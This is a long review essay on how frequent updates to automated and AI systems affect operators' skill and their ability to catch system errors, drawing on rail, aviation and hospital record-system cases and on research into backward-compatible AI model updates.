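# How frequent system updates affect operators' proficiency and their oversight of automated systems

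## What does an update change for the person who runs the system?

Pilots, train drivers, doctors and control-room staff work with automated systems that keep changing after delivery. An operator is anyone who runs, supervises or relies on such a system at work and can act when it makes an error. An update is any change to a system already in use, whether to its screens, functions, behaviour or the AI model inside it. Operators learn a system through training and use, and each update can make some of that knowledge wrong.

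British train drivers ran into this on 9 August 2019. Shortly before five in the afternoon several generators dropped off the national grid, and the frequency of the power supply fell from its normal 50 hertz to 48.8. Protective software on 29 commuter trains of Govia Thameslink Railway cut the power to the motors within a fifth of a second, and the drivers could not get them going again. The company's control room then radioed one instruction to all of them, to carry out a battery reset. Seven trains recovered. The other 22 stood where they were until a technician reached them with a laptop. The difference lay in the software, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020), the rail regulator's account of the day. Siemens, which built the trains, was partway through installing a new version across the fleet. Under version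 3.25 a driver could clear the lock-out with a reset; under version 3.27 only a technician could. (The regulator's figures do not quite agree with each other: its conclusion counts 30 trains that needed a technician. The trade magazine RAIL has different numbers again, but the same cause.)

Siemens made the change because a battery reset cleared many kinds of lock-out, only some of which came from dangerous faults, and a driver anxious to keep the service running might unknowingly send power back into damaged equipment. The new version took that decision away from the driver. Siemens also included low supply frequency in the list of triggers, but later accepted that it should not have. The regulator did not record whether anyone had told the drivers about the change, so it is unclear whether this was a silent update, meaning one made without telling users.

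Two questions follow from that afternoon. The first is whether operators of a system that keeps changing ever become proficient, meaning able to do the task to a set standard, including under pressure and when the system fails. The second is whether they keep their oversight, meaning the ability to notice that an automated system is wrong or outside its limits and to correct or stop it in time.

### Four kinds of change

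Some updates change only appearance and layout, such as the position of a button or the label on a menu. The operator has to relearn where to look and what to press, and old habits can make performance worse for a while, which psychologists call negative transfer. These changes are visible, though, and an operator who reaches for a missing button notices at once. Designers can also limit these problems by keeping interfaces consistent. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's review of research with the US Air Force in mind, cites a standard that requires design teams to apply the same interface rules from one software version to the next.

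Other updates add or remove functions, so the operator has to relearn what they can do themselves and what they must ask someone else to do. An operator can often ignore an added function for months without harm, but may discover that an update has removed a function only when they need it. Large dips in supply frequency are unusual, so a driver could have run trains on the new software for a long time without needing the reset that no longer worked.

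An update can also change how a system behaves without changing what the screen looks like, which is harder to notice. Duncan Aviation's *Troubleshooting Honeywell FMS Waypoint Sequencing And Overshoot After NZ 6.1 Upgrade* (2026) gives an example from business aviation. After an update to their navigation computers, some aircraft began heading for the next point on the route as much as 20 miles early, turned too shallowly and overshot. Duncan, a maintenance firm, warned that this could look like a hardware fault or a software bug, although the fix was to change a configuration setting. Rogers described another hidden change in *FMS Position Drift with Gulfstream G350/450/550 ASC-912B Certification*. That update was meant to qualify Gulfstream jets for a newer standard of air-traffic communication, but an unrelated change in it caused errors in the aircraft's displayed position on the airport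 chart and on the synthetic view of the outside world. A pilot who had read about the purpose of the update would have had no reason to check the position display.

In such cases, the operator has to relearn when to believe the system, and nothing on the screen prompts them to start. They can learn this only from cases in which the old and new versions behave differently. If that is one case in 200 and the operator handles 20 cases a day, the first difference takes an average of ten working days to appear. The operator still has to recognise it as a change in the system and not attribute it to a worn part or an odd case.

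The procedures around a system can also change while its software stays the same. According to the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *B787 Navigation Software Anomalies* (2025), a Boeing 787 on approach in July 2025 turned early to line up with the runway, which took it towards high terrain. The crew turned it back at once. They had just briefed a recent bulletin warning pilots about false captures of the runway's guidance beam, which gave them something new to watch for although the aircraft had not changed. The captain, whose report NASA published without verifying it, suggested a software update as the remedy.

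A single update can combine several of these changes. Version 3.27 took a function away from the driver, left a familiar action available that no longer had its old effect, and introduced technician visits, for which the railway had too few technicians that evening.

### Watching instead of operating

The 787 crew were doing what engineers call supervisory control. Instead of operating by hand, the operator sets the automation its task, monitors it, diagnoses problems and intervenes. In *Supervisory Control Systems*, Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983) found such jobs in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban transit and patient monitoring. A National Academies committee's summary of decades of research shows that operators struggle with this work because their attention lapses over long watches, they trust the automation too much or too little, and designers give them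 too little information. The committee adds that systems which learn and change over time need to show more of their workings, since people cannot work well with a system whose behaviour they cannot predict.

Prediction depends on a mental model, which is what a person believes about how a system behaves and when it fails. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), like many other works, describes this model as a simplified picture of the world that people use to take in new information and make predictions. The part that matters for oversight is the error boundary, which separates the cases a system gets right from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) formally defines the error boundary for an AI adviser that recommends *h(x)* on a case *x*, as a function *f* that is true where the recommendation is correct and false where it is not. A second function,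 *m*, represents the operator's trust. It uses only the features of the case that the operator can see, and is true wherever they trust the advice. The operator accepts a mistake when *m* is true and *f* is false, and rejects good advice when *m* is false and *f* is true.

Learning the boundary takes practice and usually some mistakes. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, online workers accepted or overrode an AI's advice on whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective. A worker earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 for accepting wrong advice, and neither gained nor lost by overriding. The paper follows one worker whose AI was wrong about every small circle. She first learned to override small red circles, then small blue ones, and made most of her wrong decisions before about the 45th round. She made one more error before she saw that the colour was irrelevant.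 The rule involved only two features, and she learned the outcome of every decision immediately. Operators should need longer when their systems' failures follow a more complicated pattern and they learn the outcomes late or never.

A good mental model of a system can help an operator work around its failures, as well as choose when to switch it on. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a strategy-game study in which researchers planted failures in an AI. For instance, the AI would stop attacking if an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who had worked out the rule drew the enemy out of that corner first. The paper also suggests that a simpler and more consistent AI may make a better team with people than a more capable one, though the study did not measure this.

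Nobody knows the whole error boundary of a complicated system, and Lee and See write in *Trust in automation* that trust guides reliance when a complete understanding of the automation is impractical. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, take this idea from Muir's 1987 work and describe the result as the absence of both misuse and disuse. In practice, trust has to be calibrated case by case. An operator who relies on a system 95% of the time because it is right 95% of the time may still rely on it in cases where it is wrong.

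### A skilled user who cannot oversee

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will soon be back in hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. Then the developer installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and nobody tells her about the new errors.

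An update can lead to worse decisions even when it makes the software more accurate. In a hypothetical example, the old version gets 50 out of 1,000 patients wrong. The operator knows its weak spots and catches 40 of those errors, which leaves ten bad decisions. The new version gets only 20 wrong, but all of them are elderly patients, whose results she no longer checks, so all 20 errors lead to bad decisions.

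The clinician is as skilled a user as she was before the update. She enters the data correctly, reads the output quickly, and could assess her patients without the system if it went down. She would pass a proficiency test that included a complete breakdown, but that test would miss the problem, because a breakdown is obvious and the updated version's new errors look exactly like good advice. Training records and speed of work would not reveal the problem either. Somebody would have to give her cases on which the new version fails and see whether she objects.

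### Why developers update often

Continuous delivery means releasing software in small, frequent updates instead of occasional large versions. It grew out of agile development, a method more than 20 years old in which programmers work in cycles of a few weeks, deliver a usable version early and then improve it. Companies that sell AI assistants now replace the underlying model several times a year, and the US Department of Defense asks for rapid, iterative delivery in its acquisition rules.

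According to the National Academies, frequent updates give users improvements sooner and let developers respond as needs change or become clearer, without having to settle every requirement at the start. Updates also matter for security, because a vulnerability stays open on every machine the patch has not reached. The UK government's *Guidance on rail rolling stock procurement specifications cyber security* includes a section on patching.

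When faults are corrected slowly, operators have to remember them and work around them until the update arrives. Boeing slides on the 747's flight-management software list an update that fixes 19 high-priority problems, including bad predictions of fuel and speed. Certification flights ended in February 2025, and Boeing expected to release the update in the third quarter of 2026. In the power cut of August 2019, a fix came too late to prevent part of the power loss. The output of Hornsea-1, an offshore wind farm, fell from 799 to 62 megawatts when its control system responded badly to a lightning strike. According to the *GB power disruption 9 August 2019 final report* by E3C, a British committee on energy emergencies, the manufacturer had already written software that would have prevented this and planned to install it on 14 August, five days after the power cut. Engineers installed it on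 10 August instead. They had prepared it for a problem they expected only when the farm reached full capacity, and did not know it was urgent.

That same afternoon, one update stranded trains, and the power cut happened partly because another update had not been made. The National Academies would let developers keep releasing updates frequently, but ask them to test with users before any update that changes what the system displays or how it behaves. They warn that seemingly small changes can have unexpected results and that quick development tends to skimp on testing.

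### Frequency, and what people mistake for it

Update frequency is the number of updates in a given time, regardless of how much each one changes. A single update, such as a new control system installed over a weekend, may require more relearning than a year of weekly corrections. Total relearning therefore depends on both the number of updates and how much of the operator's knowledge each one makes outdated. A developer who moves from yearly to monthly releases may deliver the same changes in smaller portions or many more changes, and the operator may have much more to relearn in the second case.

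Having several versions in service at once is a separate problem. The control room's instruction failed on most of the trains because two versions were in service and one instruction could not fit both. This can happen with a single update if it is installed gradually. Even a quick installation takes time. Govia Thameslink Railway's *GTR and Siemens Mobility update entire 717 fleet* reports that a later signalling upgrade of the smaller of the two train fleets took just under three months. Frequent updates can increase the number of versions in service. If new versions came out monthly and each took three months to reach every train, as many as four could be running at once. A company can prevent this by finishing one installation before it starts the next.

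Even if every driver had known version 3.27 perfectly, the 22 trains would still have waited for a technician, because the poorly designed software imposed a permanent lock-out in a situation that did not call for one. Better training might have spared the drivers some fruitless resets and led the control room to send for technicians sooner. The National Academies make the general point that training can never substitute for proper design and testing. The stranded trains are therefore good evidence that an update can take control away from an operator, but they provide almost no evidence about how often updates should come.

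To isolate the effect of frequency, a study would have to vary the interval between updates and hold everything else constant. For example, some operators could receive four changes together halfway through the trial, others could receive the same four one at a time, and a comparison group could keep the original system throughout. Everyone would need the same announcements and training time for each change, and everyone within a group would use the same version. Operators who received the last change late would still have had less practice with the final version when the trial ended, so the researchers would have to count errors over the whole trial and then test everyone again after equal practice.

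Researchers would also need to measure oversight separately from ordinary performance, by planting failures near the error boundary and recording who catches them and how quickly. Asking operators to predict what the system will do in a given case, a method the National Academies list, would show whether their mental models had kept up. Researchers would need to measure the size of an update, too. The National Academies committee wants new tests with people after every "meaningful" software change, but concedes that the term still lacks a definition. For AI advisers, Bansal and colleagues offer a partial answer by measuring the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. An update is compatible if the new version gets all of those cases right.

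Their experiment is close to the design needed to test update frequency, but it isolates the effect of the kind of update. Workers played 150 rounds of a game, and the AI changed once, after round 75. The change differed between groups, and the experiment also compared them with play without any update. The game's software lets an experimenter change the AI at any round, so a test of frequency would need more rounds and more updates but could use the same software.

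## Do repeated software changes keep users from becoming proficient?

Operators lose some skill when a system changes and regain some of it with practice. Whether they become proficient under frequent updates depends on how much skill they lose with each update and whether they recover it before the next one. Psychologists have studied learning and relearning for more than a century, mostly with word lists and later with office software. Much of the evidence from real work comes from hospitals, which often change their patient-record software and can measure staff performance before and after.

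### How practice builds a skill

People improve quickly at a new task and then more and more slowly. Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, two American researchers on learning and computing, described this pattern as the power law of practice. In its simplest form, the time a person needs for the *n*th attempt is

*T(n) = T(1) × n^(−a)*

where *T(1)* is the time for the first attempt and *a* sets how steeply the time falls. If *a* is 0.3, a value chosen here for illustration, a task that takes 20 seconds at first takes 10 seconds on the tenth attempt, 5 on the hundredth and 2.5 on the thousandth.

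*Dips and Ceilings* (Scarr, Cockburn and colleagues, 2011) uses this curve as a rough picture of how people learn software, and connects it with stages of learning that the psychologist John Anderson described. Beginners consciously work out what to do. With practice, they learn which action fits each situation, until they can do it automatically while thinking about something else. This last stage matters most in an emergency, when an operator needs to give the problem their full attention instead of searching for the right button.

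Something like this curve appears in ordinary work, though not for every task. *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on the Duration of Patients' Visits* includes observations made a year apart at one primary care centre. Patients' time at reception fell from 5.5 minutes to 0.9 as staff grew used to the record system, while the consultation with the doctor stayed at about three minutes. The researchers timed only about 15 visits at each stage, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

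Individual learners also improve less smoothly than the formula suggests. *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps* reanalyses two classic studies of skilled performance and finds people who stop improving, get worse for a time while they try out a new method, and then do better than before. A fall in performance can therefore be a stage in learning a better method, and researchers who measure only the fall will miss the later gain.

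Skills also fade without use, as US Army researchers have measured on digital equipment. This makes updates harder to adapt to. An operator may learn about a changed function in training, not need it for months, and by then remember only the old procedure, which they practised for years.

### When a command moves

Old learning can make a new task easier as well as cause negative transfer. In 1949 the psychologist Charles Osgood brought together experiments, mostly on lists of words and syllables, that seemed to contradict one another. He explained the results by how similar the old and new situations are and how similar the required responses are. Old learning helps when a somewhat different situation calls for the same response, but it hurts when the same situation calls for a different response, especially the opposite one. It makes little difference when the situation is entirely unfamiliar.

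A control-room operator at a waterworks might acknowledge alarms about forty times a shift by pressing a button at the bottom right of the screen. Suppose an update moves that button to the bottom left and puts a new one in its old place, which silences all alarms for ten minutes. The next alarm makes the same sound as before, so the operator presses the bottom-right button out of habit and silences every alarm before reading the label.

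If the operator notices, they start to look before they press, which returns them to the slow, conscious stage of learning for this one command. After some weeks they reach for the bottom left without thinking. The old habit may still return when they are tired or when several alarms sound at once, which is when silencing the panel would do the most harm.

Moving the button would have caused far less trouble if the developer had left its old place empty. The operator would have pressed the empty spot, lost a second and remembered the change. If the developer had changed every colour on the screen but not moved the button, the operator would have kept almost all of their skill. The number of visible changes is therefore a poor guide to how much an operator must relearn, as the train drivers found with their battery reset.

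Experienced operators can lose the most from such a change. On the illustrative curve above, if an update returns an operator on their thousandth attempt to the level of a tenth attempt, they take 7.5 seconds longer each time. An operator on their twentieth attempt would take about 2 seconds longer. These delays affect only the commands that changed. An operator's skill consists of many separate routines, so an update makes them a beginner again only if it replaces nearly all of those routines.

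### Experiments on changing methods

Scarr and colleagues call the fall in performance after users switch methods "the dip". They expect its size to depend on how much the new method differs from the old, both in what the commands can do and in how the user gives them. They built Blur, a program that lets people control ordinary Windows software by typing command names. When the user clicks a button, Blur briefly displays the command they could have typed instead. Each mouse action has exactly one typed equivalent, so the user can keep thinking about the task in the same steps.

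Twenty people from a local university used Microsoft PowerPoint to rearrange shapes on a slide, repeating each arrangement 12 times. When they could work as they pleased, all of them switched from the mouse to Blur within five attempts. Their average time rose from 20.5 seconds just before the switch to 20.9 seconds just after it, and by the third attempt after switching they were as fast as people using the mouse. When the researchers later asked them to use Blur as much as possible, they finished their last repetitions in 6.8 seconds, compared with 8.1 seconds with the mouse.

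The same people then had to use the shortcuts built into Microsoft Office, which involve pressing Alt and a string of letters (H, G, A, L to align objects on the left). None of them had tried these shortcuts voluntarily. They averaged 20 seconds, about twice their time with the mouse, even though they had practised similar tasks throughout the session. They improved greatly with repetition, but disliked the shortcuts so much that the researchers thought they would have stopped using them at once if allowed.

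Two ways of giving the same commands thus led to very different performance losses, which is good evidence against using a single figure for the loss caused by an interface change. It is weaker evidence about updates, because participants chose whether to use Blur and could go back to the mouse, whereas an update usually removes the old method. The compulsory shortcuts are closer to an update in that respect, but an update seldom replaces every command with a code.

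Screen layout matters for a related reason. Scarr and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who knew where an item was could quickly decide where to go, while people who didn't had to search by eye, which is slower. Software that rearranges its buttons whenever the user resizes a window disrupts this memory even without an update. Developers can preserve it by adding new functions in unused space instead of re-sorting the menu with each release.

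People also tend to keep using a method that works well enough, even when a faster one is available. An update that removes the old method can make them learn another. Whether they end up better off depends on the replacement's design, as the hospital studies show more clearly.

### What happened in hospitals

Hospital staff use electronic health record software to look up patients' histories, order tests and record treatment. Vendors and hospitals upgrade it every three to twelve months. *The Impact of an Organization-Wide Electronic Health Record (EHR) System Upgrade* (Wong, Sexton and Sanford, 2022) examined an August 2020 upgrade at an American teaching hospital that made 828 changes at once. The training sheet listed only 15 of them as changes for physicians, along with 8 general ones, and the vendor rated none as needing substantial training.

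Wong and colleagues found that physicians spent an average of 104.7 minutes a day in the system before the upgrade and 103.4 minutes after it, with no significant difference overall or within any department. This is the most direct evidence that staff can adapt to a routine upgrade without measurable loss, but it has two large gaps.

The researchers had to leave out the first three weeks after the upgrade because their data came in monthly blocks, so they would have missed a physician who struggled for two weeks and then recovered. Results also varied widely between physicians. A simple calculation from the published figures gives a range from about 17 minutes saved per day to about 14 minutes lost, so the study could have missed a change that a busy physician would notice.

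This study, like any that compares the weeks before and after an upgrade, also cannot detect a lasting loss of skill from repeated upgrades. The upgrade was a regular quarterly one, so its users had presumably been through earlier ones. If constant upgrades had kept them all slightly less skilled than they could have been, they would have been equally slow before and after August, and the comparison would not have shown the loss. Only a comparison group on an unchanged system could reveal it.

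Performance drops much more clearly when hospitals replace the whole record system. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another* (Miake-Lye, Cogan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 40 publications on such replacements. Four of the studies measured the time clinicians spent on patients and in the record before and after the change, and all four found an immediate loss of productivity. A glaucoma practice returned to its earlier productivity after six months. At a large academic health system, reports of medication safety problems in children rose fivefold, then returned to normal within three months.

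The largest of the long studies tracked 41 measures monthly for six and a half years at Intermountain, an American hospital group. Four hospitals and 39 clinics changed systems, and two hospitals and ten clinics that had not yet changed served as a comparison group. Emergency department waiting times rose, then recovered within a year. Blood pressure control in diabetic patients worsened in all four regions with data and recovered in two of them after 7 to 16 months. The numbers of new patients and laboratory tests fell and had not recovered when the study ended.

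Those last two results could have causes other than a permanent loss of some skill, since neither count measures how well anyone uses the software. A clinic may take fewer new patients because managers have cut the appointment list, and a new ordering screen may discourage needless tests.

Interviews at an American hospital system for veterans illustrate the same ambiguity. In *Assessing Electronic Health Record (EHR) Use during a Major EHR Transition*, one participant estimated that a task that took five minutes in the old system had at first taken 45 minutes in the new one and now took 25. The participant attributed the remaining delay to the system itself, since the staff had become familiar with it. If that is right, the clinicians had become proficient, but the new software was slower to use. Studies that measure only time cannot distinguish slower software from a failure to learn.

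#### Nurses who got better at almost everything

Reale, Ariosto and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring skill by testing people directly. In *Medication Safety Amid Technological Change*, nurses at Vanderbilt University Medical Center worked through simulated tasks with a barcode system for giving medicines. Twelve nurses used the old system. Fourteen tried the new one after an hour of training, before the hospital introduced it, and nine returned four months after its introduction. Seven nurses took part in all three rounds.

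| Task | Old system | New system, before introduction | New system, four months after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a patient's drip to a new order | 17% | 54% | 100% |
| Giving complex insulin doses | 50% | 57% | 78% |
| Recording doses given while the system was down, then giving a further medicine | 92% | 64% | 22% |

*Share of nurses who completed the task correctly.*

By the end, the seven nurses who completed every round made 53% fewer safety-related errors than they had with the old system and finished tasks 22% faster. They became better at most of their everyday tasks, even though the replacement was as disruptive as any in this literature. Performance on the drip task improved partly because the new system filled in the flow rate, which nurses had often missed before.

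The nurses got worse, however, at the task involving a system failure. When a hospital's computers fail, nurses write doses on paper and enter them later, marking them as given during the failure. Four months after the change, seven of the nine nurses entered these doses as if they had given them normally. They had done better after one hour of training, before they had worked with the system.

Four months of daily practice may have made the normal way of recording a dose automatic, so the nurses applied it to a case that looked almost the same. This would be negative transfer within the new system. They may instead have forgotten the special procedure, which they seldom needed, or the new software may have made it hard to find. Nine nurses at one hospital are too few to show which explanation is correct. But averaging the results over all tasks would have made the change look successful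 and hidden a serious weakness in what staff do when the system fails.

#### Did patients come to harm?

The best-known study of patient outcomes, Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016), found no significant change in deaths, readmissions or adverse safety events at 17 American hospitals that introduced a new record system. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the study compared these with 399 other hospitals over the 90 days before and after the change, and excluded hospitals that introduced the system in stages. Harvard Medical School's *Allaying Fears* reports that the result also held for hospitals that switched from one electronic system to another.

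Deaths and readmissions are an imprecise measure of operators' skill, however. A nurse who takes twice as long to find a dose may stay late and give it correctly, and a pharmacist may catch a wrong order before it reaches the patient. In both cases, the loss of skill takes up staff time and attention but does not increase deaths. The commentary *Electronic Health Record Transitions* acknowledges that deaths do not rise after a switch, but adds that physicians move between tasks more often and that many adverse events, such as incorrect doses, are almost certainly connected with the change.

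HealthExec quotes Barnett and colleagues on one exception, a hospital where mortality more than doubled in the five months after it activated a new system for physicians' orders. A count of errors can also hide a change in how dangerous they are. When paediatric wards moved from paper to electronic prescribing, the rate of clinical prescribing errors stayed about the same for the first 70 days, but the rate of errors that could have injured a child rose by 62%, according to *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*. Moving from paper to a screen is a much larger change than a software upgrade, so the 62% figure does not apply to upgrades.

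### What users say about constant change

Only the surveys in this research deal with continual change itself. Management researchers call the strain of using technology at work technostress. One source of it is techno-uncertainty, which *The mediating role of coping behavior on the age-technostress relationship* describes as "the feeling that ICT is constantly changing". To measure it, researchers ask respondents to rate four statements on a numbered scale. One is "There are constant changes in computer software in our organization", and the others are similar statements about hardware, networks and new technology.

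Tarafdar, Tu and colleagues (2007), in *The Impact of Technostress on Role Stress and Productivity*, used survey data to examine whether people under more technostress are less productive. Ragu-Nathan, Tarafdar and colleagues (2008), in *The consequences of technostress for end users in organizations*, examined how technostress relates to job satisfaction, commitment to the employer and the intention to stay. The questionnaire drew on 608 people in five organisations. *A new scale to assess technostress levels in an Italian banking context* criticises the sample because the researchers chose organisations through their own contacts and respondents selected themselves.

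The detailed results give little support to the idea that constant software change makes people less satisfied with their jobs. Ragu-Nathan and colleagues found that technostress as a whole was associated with lower job satisfaction (regression coefficient −0.15). But the coefficients for techno-uncertainty, the part of technostress that comes from constant software change, were between −0.01 and 0.03, and none was distinguishable from zero. Overload, job insecurity and the intrusion of work into private life were more clearly linked to lower satisfaction, with coefficients of roughly −0.08 to −0.15.

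The wording of the statements may explain this. An employee who agrees that software changes constantly is describing the organisation, and may find the changes tiresome or welcome. The scale is nevertheless widely used as a measure of strain. *Beyond technology usefulness* applies it to physicians and describes techno-uncertainty as "uncertainty driven by continual technology updates". The questionnaire records what people report about their work. It does not test whether they can find a moved command or notice a wrong output, so a high score cannot show that a person has failed to become proficient.

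Complaints about particular updates are easier to find than praise. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) reviews studies in which people put off updates because they feared losing features or having to change how they work, and switched off automatic updates after bad experiences. Spotify's 2019 update removed features that listeners used to organise their music and caused widespread frustration. In a diary study that Wong and colleagues cite, 14 people recorded four weeks with a new operating system and noted twice as many bad changes as good ones. Six of them planned to delay future upgrades, avoid them, or find a way around the long wait. A clinician writing in Physicians Practice (2024) describes having to relearn the record system after each upgrade, with little gain in efficiency.

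People who refuse updates because of this dislike keep their skill in the old version, but they are also left with its faults and face a larger change when they finally have to upgrade.

Some users welcome new features. Tarafdar et al. have developed a scale for what they call techno-eustress, or good stress, which covers four ways systems challenge and motivate people to improve their work. Most of the Vanderbilt nurses said they were excited about their new system, although the learning curve made them nervous. Their excitement was as poor a guide to skill as complaints are. They made half as many safety-related errors with the new system as with the old one, but after four months they rated it lower, at 63.6 out of 100 against 69.6. The ratings alone would suggest that the nurses were slightly worse off, although the sample is so small that the difference in ratings may be chance.

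Good design can also produce gains that practice with a poor version would not. Mazur, Mosaly and colleagues (2019), in *Association of the Usability of Electronic Health Records With Cognitive Workload*, gave physicians either a standard record system or an improved one in a simulation. Those with the improved version scored 98% on managing abnormal test results, against 68% for the others, and took no longer. The physicians did not switch between versions, so the experiment did not measure the effects of relearning. It does show that a hospital can miss out on better management of test results if it keeps a bad interface to protect its staff's habits.

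### Temporary dips and permanent beginners

A weaker claim is that each update causes a temporary dip in performance. The hospital studies support this well for large changes. It is plausible for small ones too, since users have to relearn any command that moves, but Wong and colleagues did not observe the weeks in which the dip would have occurred, and the dip with Blur lasted a few attempts. An organisation that assumes there is no dip at all has no measurement to support that assumption.

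The stronger claim is that operators whose system keeps changing never become proficient. This would be true of everyday work only if successive updates disrupted much the same routines and each arrived before operators had recovered from the last. The recoveries that took six months or a year followed the replacement of an entire system, which no hospital does every quarter. The quarterly upgrade changed 15 things for physicians, so those recovery times don't show that staff fall further behind with each upgrade.

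Repeated updates might make each dip in proficiency deeper or shallower. An operator who has learned several layouts may confuse them under pressure, but one who has been through many upgrades may also get better at reading release notes, checking labels and distrusting old habits for the first few days. We can't tell from these studies which effect occurs, because none varied the frequency of updates. Their data come from following people through one change, comparing separate groups or asking people about their experience.

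The stronger claim is most credible for procedures that operators rarely use. Nurses give medicines every day and soon relearn how to record them. But they may go months without a computer failure, so two successive updates can change the procedure for handling one before they ever use it. More time between updates would not help much if nobody practised in the interval. A hospital could test this claim by repeating the downtime exercise before and after each quarterly upgrade, and by keeping the interface unchanged on one group of wards for a year, apart from security fixes.

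## What happens to human judgment when an automated adviser is updated?

Hospital staff know they have something to relearn when a screen is rearranged, but a clinician may not realize this when her AI adviser starts making different mistakes. She can lose the skill of knowing when to disagree with the adviser.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (*Updates in Human-AI Teams*, 2019) tested how updating an automated adviser affects the decisions of paid online workers, and proposed a way to train new versions so that they do less harm to those decisions.

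### The compatibility score

As a formula, their measure of compatibility is:

*C(h₁, h₂) = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right*

Here *h₁* is the old version and *h₂* the new one. A fully compatible update scores 1. Correcting the old version's errors does not raise the score, which covers only cases the old version got right.

No user trusts exactly the cases that the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define a looser standard, local compatibility, which requires the new version to be right only where the old version was right and a particular user trusted it. The same update can then harm a trusting user but not a wary one. A developer with thousands of users cannot track what each of them believes, so in practice the compatibility score has to cover all users.

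An invented example shows how much can depend on an update's compatibility with the old version. The old version gets 80 of 100 cases right. The user knows which 20 to override and gets 90% of those right, so together they get 98 right. The new version gets 90 right, but 8 of its 10 errors fall among the 80 cases where the user trusts it. It therefore gets 72 of the 80 cases the old version got right, a compatibility of 0.9.

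| | Right after accepting the advice | Right after overriding it | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 98 |
| New version, user keeps old habits | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90 |
| New version, user has relearned the boundary | 90 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 99 |

*Illustrative figures, not data from a study.*

Until the user relearns which cases the system gets wrong, she adds nothing, since the new version would score 90 if she accepted all its answers. She still works as hard as before on the 20 cases she overrides, but the new version would get 18 of those right without her. She would also score 90 by redoing all 100 cases herself, if she is right 90% of the time throughout. To reach 99, she has to know where the new errors are. That is one more correct case per hundred than before the update, and whether it makes up for the eight lost per hundred while she learns depends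 on how long the new version stays in service.

If the new version's ten errors had all been among the 20 cases the user already overrides, compatibility would have been 1. The team would have stayed at 98 on the first day, and she could have taken her time learning which overrides were no longer necessary.

### Training a model to keep what it got right

Developers normally train a model to minimise a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. The loss takes no account of the earlier version, so a new error on a case that users trust costs no more than an old error on a case they always check. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, which they call dissonance:

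*new loss = L + λ × D*

The new version is trained to minimize *L* + *λD*, where *L* is the ordinary loss and *D* equals *L* on cases the old version got right and zero on all others. The developer chooses the weight *λ*. With *λ* at 1, a mistake on a case the old version got right is penalized twice as heavily as the same mistake elsewhere. With *λ* at 0, compatibility has no effect on training. The researchers also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities, but this pushes it to copy the old mistakes too, unless the imitation is limited to cases the old version got right.

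To see how compatible ordinary updates are, they simulated updates on three datasets. The models predicted whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would fail to repay, and whether a patient would die in hospital. In each simulation, the old version was trained on 200 examples and the new one on 5,000, with no dissonance penalty. The table gives averages over 500 runs. The ROC score measures how well a model ranks cases by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

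| Type of model | Prediction | ROC, old | ROC, new | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Death in hospital | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Death in hospital | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

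Every new version ranked cases better than its predecessor but failed on at least 24% of the cases its predecessor had got right. These updates were large, increasing the training set from 200 examples to 5,000. An update that adds a month of data to an already large set would probably cause fewer such errors.

The 0.40 is also odd. If the old version was right in a share *a* of cases, the new one can be right in at most *0.4a + (1 − a)* of them, which exceeds *a* only when *a* is below about 62.5%. So either the old mortality model was less accurate than that, or the new one ranked patients better but gave the right yes-or-no answer less often. In the second case, part of the incompatibility may come from the cutoff between yes and no, which a developer could change without retraining the model.

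With the penalty, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy. For logistic regression, accuracy hardly fell as compatibility began to rise, then fell more steeply. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), a plain-language account by members of the research team, suggests that engineers plot accuracy against compatibility and pick a point on the curve. Where full compatibility would reduce accuracy too much, they would have to explain the change to users instead.

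The penalty compares each version only with the one before it, so losses can accumulate when a system changes often. Suppose that each of four updates scores 0.9 and breaks a tenth of the cases that the original version got right and that still worked. After the fourth, the system is right on only 66% of the cases that the original got right, although no single update looked alarming. The habits a user formed on the original would be badly out of date. A developer who could score 1 on every update would avoid this accumulation, and might release as often as they liked without creating new hazards for users, at least as far as error boundaries are concerned.

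### The drop after round 75

In the assembly-line game described earlier, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% at round 75. For some workers, its error boundary stayed the same. For others, the boundary went from two features to three. A compatible update could narrow the AI's errors from blue squares to small blue squares, for example, while an incompatible update introduced errors on objects the AI used to get right.

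Workers who received the compatible update did better than before. Those who received the incompatible one did worse than workers who had no update, even though their AI had become more accurate. Since the two updated versions were equally accurate and equally complicated, the difference must come from where each version made errors. The incompatible group's performance levelled out again as they learned where the updated AI made errors.

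This is good evidence that incompatibility does harm, but the size of the harm depends on the payments. With perfect play, five extra percentage points of accuracy over the last 75 rounds were worth at most 15 cents. Accepting a single wrong verdict cost 16 cents, so one new mistake could cancel the whole gain from the better AI. Bansal and colleagues set the penalty high to imitate medicine or criminal justice. In a job where a missed error is about as harmful as a needless check, an incompatible update would do less damage, and its benefits might outweigh the harm immediately.

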